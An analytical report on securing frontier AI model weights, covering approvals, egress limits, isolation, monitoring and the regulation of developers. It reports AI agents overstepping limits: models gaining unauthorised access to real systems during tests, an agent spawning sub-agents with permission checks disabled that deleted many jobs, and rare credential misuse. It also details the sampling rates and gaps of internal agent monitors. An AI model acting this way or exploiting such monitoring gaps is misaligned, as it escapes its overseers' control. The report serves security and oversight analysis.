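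Approval only works if the second person actually checks the request. Anthropic has found this difficult with its coding agents, which usually ask an employee before running an unfamiliar command. The employee's review seems weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop paying attention. Requests for weights are presumably rarer, so approvers may check them more carefully, but that could change if every experiment required a request.

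### Approved software, devices and staff

Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its employees' computers, so malicious software should not start even if it gets onto one. Only company-managed devices can log in to the systems containing weights. Staff log in with a physical key that works only on the genuine site, which makes fake login pages much less useful to attackers. If someone steals a valid login, the systems still reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.

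These measures mainly guard against professional hackers and criminal groups, who often depend on careless staff and widely available tools. A leading intelligence agency may know of a flaw in one of the approved programs, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop such an agency.

Approved programs also contain other people's code. In 2024, Anthropic planned to scan outside software packages before anyone could download them, and to require a record of where each package came from. These measures help against attackers who tamper with a supplier's product to reach its customers.

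Staff vetting addresses insiders, including spies who apply for jobs and employees who are bribed or threatened after they join. A check at hiring can't detect the second kind, so one of the seven candidate projects was continuous vetting for high-risk roles, with set criteria and reporting requirements. Anthropic started two of the seven in April but not this one, though it may do some vetting outside that programme. Vetting is one of the few measures that might stop someone who is authorised to open the files. It is also intrusive, and a company that screens people too strictly may lose researchers it needs.

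The 2024 plan also included regular searches of the company's premises for intruders and listening devices, which mostly concern industrial spies and states.

### Limits on outgoing data

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the systems that hold it can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day, copying it takes

1,000 / 10 = 100 days.

At half a byte per weight, the file is half as large and the copy takes 50 days. Developers often store weights in less space to make a model cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality, so a defender should plan for the shorter time. Without a rate limit, an attacker could copy the full terabyte in about two hours. Anthropic uses such limits but doesn't publish the rate.

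This measure applies to anyone who tries to send the weights out over the network, whether a criminal, a state or an employee. Data centres also need physical security, because someone could carry the weights out of the building on a storage device.

A limit on its own only delays the theft. If nobody checks the traffic, the thief has the whole model after 100 days. If staff have a 2% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance that they miss it for the whole period is

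0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

For a 50-day transfer, it is about 36%. But the days are unlikely to be fully independent, because a monitoring gap that hides the transfer on the first day will probably still be there on the last.

The delay also means that the thief gets an older model. A three-terabyte model would take 300 days, or about ten months, to copy, and open-weight models trail the best released ones by only about four to seven months. By the time the copy was complete, the thief might be able to download an equally good model for free. The delay is less reassuring for an unreleased model that the developer uses for its own research.

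The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A low limit is practical for servers that only send out answers, because text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes holds about 2.5 billion tokens. But a low limit is impractical for researchers who move training data and saved weights between clusters.

Limiting how much data can leave the network does very little to protect short secrets. A limit of ten gigabytes a day averages about 116 kilobytes a second, so the ten kilobytes that might hold a month's most important secrets could leave in less than a tenth of a second. RAND points out that somebody could also read them off a colleague's screen, without using a network.

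### Encryption and isolated networks

Encryption can protect weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing addresses this gap by combining ordinary encryption with hardware that processes the decrypted data only inside a heavily protected area, according to SecurityWeek. This should help against attackers who control the rest of the machine, such as a dishonest cloud company employee or a hacker who has taken over the operating system. The developer still has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer. A study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing throughout its research was another of the seven candidates that it did not start in April.

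An isolated network has no general connection to the internet. Anthropic's version would include a few tightly limited remote connections, which it calls "green lines," and strict physical security. Such a network is one of the main defences against a state that makes stealing the weights a top priority. An agency that can't reach the network from abroad has to recruit an insider or send someone to the building, which is slower and riskier.

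A finished model can be run under strict access rules. Anthropic provides versions of Claude for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance and has to work from an accredited network. But as of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor how these customers used the models. Isolation can make it harder for outsiders to get in, but it can also make it harder for the developer to see misuse.

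Misconfiguring a network can also undo its isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had let the models reach the internet. None of the incidents involved stealing weights, but a similar mistake could open a connection into a network that holds them.

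### Monitoring and decoys

Monitoring is useful against every class of attacker because it can reveal people who have got past the other measures. Anthropic collects security logs in one place and uses software to look for unusual patterns. In 2024, it also planned to have people check who was opening the weights.

The same plan included decoys, such as fake weight files. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so an alert from a decoy is much more likely than an alert about unusual behaviour to indicate a real attack. Decoys probably work best against intruders, who know the company's systems less well than insiders do.

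False alarms are a serious problem for other kinds of monitoring. In February a Claude model checked at least 10% of the commands and code edits that coding agents made for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. The monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks and did better on three smaller sets, but Anthropic had not tested the filter, which might have discarded some real attacks that the monitor caught.

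According to the August commentary, Anthropic checked 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal requests in which models used tools. If the company picked that 0.2% independently at random, an agent that made 100 such requests would have about an 18% chance of having at least one checked. These monitors look for misbehaving models. Anthropic has separate monitors for hackers and human insiders, but an attacker could also work through an agent.

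Some agents had no monitoring. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

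### Why AI research is the hardest case

A model that only answers customers can stay on guarded servers behind a narrow interface. If a developer uses a model for AI research, hundreds of staff and thousands of agents may need it every day, and they work close to the training code and clusters that produce the next set of weights. The table gives rough judgements of how research use changes the burden of protecting the weights.

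| Measure | A model that only serves customers | A model that also does AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Few copies | The weights change only with each new version | Experiments constantly produce new weights |
| Approval by two people | A few requests, mainly for updates | Frequent requests to retrain or examine models |
| Limits on outgoing data | Only text needs to leave | Data and weights move between clusters |
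| Isolated network | Requests and answers can use one controlled link | Agents want outside code, papers and tools |
| Monitoring | Normal traffic is fairly predictable | Normal work changes with every project |

Human approval can't keep up with so many agents. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform needed one approval a day, and each approval took a minute, approvals would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. The developer has to reserve human approval for the most sensitive actions and rely on software to restrict the rest.

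Attackers can also get in through agents, because agents have their own accounts and permissions. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login details in ways the user had not intended. Some of the company's autonomous agents ran in sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, but others did not.

Isolation hampers this kind of work most. An agent might need a new code library or a paper published that morning, and on an isolated network someone would have to inspect it and bring it in. The faster the research, the more these delays matter. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, AI help cut a project from 100 days to 28. Five days of waiting due to isolation would lengthen the project by 5% without AI and by 18% with it.

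A developer can avoid some of this burden by isolating only the servers that hold the weights. Agents would run elsewhere, with internet access, and reach the model through an interface. This suits agents that write code or analyse results. It is less suitable for researchers who need to retrain the model or study its inner workings, and it leaves the training code outside the protected area.

### What strong security costs research

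Few public figures show how much money this protection costs or how much research time is lost to it. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on productivity. In April it started a small mock-up of its main workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic (2026) said in May that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also moved the deadline for the first phase, a small study of extreme security, from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could work on more immediate improvements.

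In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it gave no result. It had put little effort into physical security, so the tests may miss part of that loss. It now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future, which is easier than isolating the whole research process.

Thiergart and colleagues also want security standards for AI data centres, including their own for SL5, to be optimised for productivity and easy to update.

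A rough calculation shows how large a slowdown might be worth accepting. Suppose security slows a developer's research by 10% for a year, and its model makes progress 1.25 times as fast as normal. The developer loses 0.1 × 1.25 × 12 = 1.5 normal months. In the more cautious version of the months-gained formula, a thief who started a year behind and got the same speed-up gained 5.25 months. If the developer cares only about its lead over that thief, the security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft that year by more than

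1.5 / 5.25 ≈ 29 percentage points.

If the model triples the pace of progress, the developer loses 3.6 months and the thief would gain 21 months. Security must then lower the chance of theft by only about 17 percentage points to justify the delay. But isolation may slow the research more when the model does more of the work. If the slowdown rises to 20%, the required reduction is 34 points, more than for the modest model.

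The case for strong security therefore depends heavily on keeping the slowdown small, even when the weights are very valuable. This calculation leaves out other rivals, who would catch up while the developer worked more slowly. It also leaves out the danger to everyone else if a reckless programme stole the model. Because of that danger, a government might accept a much larger slowdown than a company would choose.

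### What developers claim and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Its 2026 risk reports list ten notable controls for weights, including approval by two people, approved software, data limits, separated networks and central monitoring. The list does not include the decoys and searches for listening devices in the 2024 plan. Anthropic may use these measures, but that plan was non-binding.

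Anthropic still claims protection only against most non-state attackers. It does not claim protection against states with novel attacks or insiders who can get access to the weights, because defending against them would take more investment than it has made so far. According to the commentary, Anthropic said in the August report that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. It also listed caveats for six of the ten controls but redacted them and did not say which six. Keeping such details from attackers is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strong the controls are.

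What OpenAI has published about sealed-off computers, and Google DeepMind about exceeding its own recommendations, is too general to show which attackers would fail.

Anthropic says it has tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which are general standards for managing data and AI systems. Audits against such standards check whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, so they don't establish whether ten experienced criminals could steal a model in several months.

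An outside expert from METR spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's agents and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This test is better evidence than Anthropic's own description of the system, but it did not cover all the protections around the weights. METR's published review of the February risk report dealt with the section on automated research.

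Anthropic also used Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft of the August report against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model took 24 minutes and that its review criticised the company for completely redacting an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, which was unusually open, but a company's own model can't replace an independent auditor.

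The Roadmap has two main goals for protecting weights. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. By 1 July 2027, it wants to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it was building more of its own. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

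The July deadline for the security improvements may be too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its Roadmap goals by then, but if both dates hold, it could have such a system several months before it finishes the improvements.

The other project that Anthropic started in April is meant to detect tampering. Its prototype checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. This would help to reveal an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced the model, but it would not stop anyone from copying the weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text that its models produce internally, which has already caught one rare, harmless error.

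### Leaks and unauthorised access so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of a closed model's weights up to December 2025. The known leaks at Meta and Mistral began with copies that Meta had given to approved outside researchers and Mistral had given to early customers. These cases support the argument for making fewer copies, but they reveal little about how well a closed developer's defences would hold against a skilled thief.

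In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed a case of unauthorised access to its models. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

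According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that nobody took any weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It could do so because the model was still running on systems Anthropic controlled.

Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had apparently missed it for weeks. In another failure, a setting on its human feedback platforms turned off the biological filters for eleven months and stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic now considers it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

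The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file doesn't remove the original, so a developer with gaps in its logs might not notice a theft until a rival released a suspiciously similar model. If a state laboratory used the stolen model only for its own research, the developer might never discover the theft.

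## Why protection depends on all developers, and what the law requires

If several companies have models of similar ability, a thief who wants help with AI research can steal from whichever company protects its weights worst. Each company's security costs it money and slows its research, but how much that security protects the rest of the world depends on how well its competitors protect their own weights.

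### The weakest of three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C have equally good models. Over a year, a foreign intelligence agency has a 5% chance of stealing A's weights, a 5% chance of stealing B's and a 50% chance of stealing C's. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets at least one copy is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 55%.

If A spends heavily and lowers its risk to 1%, the total falls only to 53%. If C instead reaches the level that A and B started from, the total falls to 14%.

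C has little reason to improve its security. A theft would mostly harm people outside the company, and better security would slow C's research while A and B continued theirs. A also has little reason to improve its security further while C's is so weak. Once C has improved, A's extra effort lowers the total risk by 3.6 percentage points instead of 1.9. Each developer's security is therefore worth more when the others are secure too, which is the main argument for acting together.

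Real models are rarely equally good, so the leader's security still matters. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that, according to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A thief nine months behind A and six months behind C would gain six months by stealing C's weights instead of nine by stealing A's.

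Companies also have selfish reasons to protect their weights, and they sometimes accept a disadvantage that their competitors don't share. Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. Mathur reports that it is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. But a six-week delay happens once, whereas a company that adopted SL4 would do research more slowly for as long as it kept that level of protection.

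### Clauses that depend on competitors

Google and Anthropic both acknowledge the problem of the weakest developer in their policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt this level. Google considers all its recommended levels to be of limited use to society if only some developers apply them.

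Google also accepts weaker security than it recommends if its protection matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, but it doesn't specify which others. In the example, A could compare itself with B and keep its standards, or with C and drop them. If all three companies had poor security and adopted the clause, none would have to improve first.

The other exception applies if Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. This makes sense for a model with modest capabilities, because there is no point in securing weights that anyone can download. But the exception also covers models that can automate AI research, and Google warns that the theft of such a model could be catastrophic. It is hard to see how the benefits of openly releasing one could outweigh the risks, although Google would make that decision.

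In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, including SL4. It also makes three commitments that depend on competitors, which apply to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

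| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and to delay its work as needed for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay its work until it does |
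| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the case in the example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the most likely situation is that Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

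Under Anthropic's own procedure, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks anyway. If Anthropic also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

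### Whether these clauses weaken the promise

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The three-developer example supports part of this argument, because A could halt its research for a year to reach SL4 and lower the chance of a theft from at least one of the three developers by only two percentage points.

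In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They note that the old promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They add that a promise to pause gives a company a reason to deny that it has reached a threshold. This is a real danger with AI research, where the threshold is hard to measure.

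Still, Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. A pause would also have required a sacrifice, which would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic finds a high risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. thezvi is harsher and argues that a company that judges its own case for safety can always convince itself if enough is at stake.

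Anthropic defends itself partly on grounds of feasibility, citing RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. That is a good reason for a company not to promise to reach SL5 alone. It doesn't show that SL4 is infeasible, so the case for making SL4 conditional has to rest on its cost and on how little it achieves while other developers' security is weak.

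One company's protection achieves more if its example changes what the others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks this effect is very strong. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, although they may have had other reasons. If A's decision to adopt SL4 led C to improve even modestly, most of the benefit would come from C's improvement.

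But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. If Anthropic claims that others copy its good examples, it can't easily deny that they may also copy its retreats.

Anthropic's promise to be careful when it has a clear lead should in principle apply when stealing its weights would be most valuable, since a clear leader's weights have no good substitute. But Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence of a lead, because its competitors also keep their best models to themselves. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has a clear lead.

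### Developers under a common regime

Anthropic recommends that developers defend their weights against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not need to treat each other as threats, because Anthropic's concern here is catastrophe rather than lost business. If one developer stole another's model but had to keep the same safeguards on it as on its own models, the theft would hurt the victim commercially without making a catastrophe much more likely.

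To rely on this, A would need to know that B's safeguards covered the models B used internally as well as those it sold. Inspectors would have to know where B's large clusters were and roughly what ran on them, or B could use a stolen copy in secret. B would have to protect its weights as well as A did, because someone outside the regime could otherwise steal A's model from B. Leaving the regime would have to be slow or have serious consequences, so that a member could not steal a model and then quit.

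Anthropic has proposed laws that would provide some of this. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, suggests that developers should describe their security to a government agency on request and regularly test their own defences. The government could block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The Decoder reports that the plan would also require each large developer to have an independent evaluator, assigned in a way that prevents companies from picking a lenient one.

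In November Amodei called for a law requiring evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's. They could check how a company uses its internal models, which an outsider can hardly do. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised this kind of access, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that evaluators aren't getting all of it, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A common regime would have the same difficulty, because its inspectors would need to see what competitors most want to steal, and each inspector would be another person who could leak it.

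The regime would also save an American developer little on security while the strongest attackers stayed outside it, because a developer that needed SL4 against Chinese intelligence would already have defences that stopped most corporate spies. The saving would become large only if the leading states joined, and their compliance would be much harder to verify. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety, so he doesn't seem to expect China to become a trusted member soon. A purely American regime would bring a greater benefit by making C improve.

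Other rules on AI research could make theft more attractive. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A thief not bound by the rule wouldn't wait. If the model tripled the rate of progress and the thief could use it at once, the thief would make nine months of normal progress in 90 days, six more than the owner. A waiting period therefore makes it more important to protect the weights while the owner waits.

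### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all regulate the security of powerful models, but none requires a particular RAND security level. The United States briefly planned to control exports of weights.

| Rule | Duty on weights | Ability at AI research | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | To publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | No separate duty | In force since January 2026 |
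| New York's RAISE Act | To publish and follow a similar framework | No separate duty | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | To provide adequate cybersecurity, with a stated goal under the Code | One of the abilities to consider when looking for risks | Duties apply since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | To obtain a licence before exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models | None | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

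SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish an explanation of how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. It must follow what it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

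The law makes a company's security more visible but doesn't set a minimum level. C could publish an honest description of weak protection and still comply. If C had a frontier model but little revenue, most of these duties wouldn't apply to it.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and property damage, caused for example by weapons or by a model that escapes its developer's control. Faster AI research doesn't count by itself. A developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a state laboratory quietly used a stolen model for research, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under that definition, even if it found out.

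New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

The EU's rules are more specific. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to name the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state, and must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. Meta refused but still has to comply with the Act.

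The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download. As in the three-developer example, stealing the weaker model would gain a thief little. A more serious gap may be that the Act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market, so it might not cover a model that a company uses for its own AI research and never sells.

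Companies also decide how to comply with these laws. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, which one critic, Nathan Calvin, calls weaker than the company's main policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports Calvin's objection that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing choices that Anthropic had made to its own disadvantage, including its support for SB 53.

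In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allies. It did not cover open-weight models or closed models weaker than the best open ones. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

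A licence requirement does little to stop hackers, who would ignore it, but it could have reduced the risk of theft by limiting the countries and data centres where developers could lawfully send copies of their weights. No replacement rule covering weights seems to have followed. The debate in Congress is now about chips, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to put stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill. Such controls could also make stolen weights less useful.

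The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In September, the leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors, but the accord is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

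A federal law could leave developers with fewer duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That could affect much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But in November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in a summary that more protective state laws would stand. Democrats will control Congress from January and may be more eager to regulate, but AP expects them to struggle because Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry.

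### Objections to tight security

Tight security could help concentrate power in a few companies, which might pull far ahead of everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. Theft would be a poor remedy, since it wouldn't give the public access to the model. Anthropic's recommended limits on insiders, up to the chief executive, address the problem more directly.

The cost of security could also drive smaller developers out of the market. Anthropic wants regulators to spare them unnecessary burdens, but exempting a small company with a frontier model would create another developer like C. Governments could instead help pay for secure data centres that several developers share.

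Another objection is that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find problems, since researchers usually can't study a model's inner workings through a user account. But companies can still publish weaker models while protecting their strongest ones from theft, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. Companies can also give outside researchers supervised access to closed models.

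But companies control that access, and they can cite security as a respectable reason to restrict it. In July Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. It argues that some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely as the company grows. The change may be sensible, but it means fewer people could notice a mistake or a misleading redaction. A legal right of access for independent evaluators would be a better safeguard than a company's promise, although more people would have to be trusted.

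Security could also intensify the rivalry between states. A closed laboratory may look like a weapons programme to other countries. If Chinese officials couldn't tell how capable American models were, they might assume the worst and rush development, and American officials might do the same. But poorly guarded weights also encourage haste, and they give rivals more reason to spend money on spying. States can also tell each other about accidents and test results without sharing weights. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this but still supports export controls.
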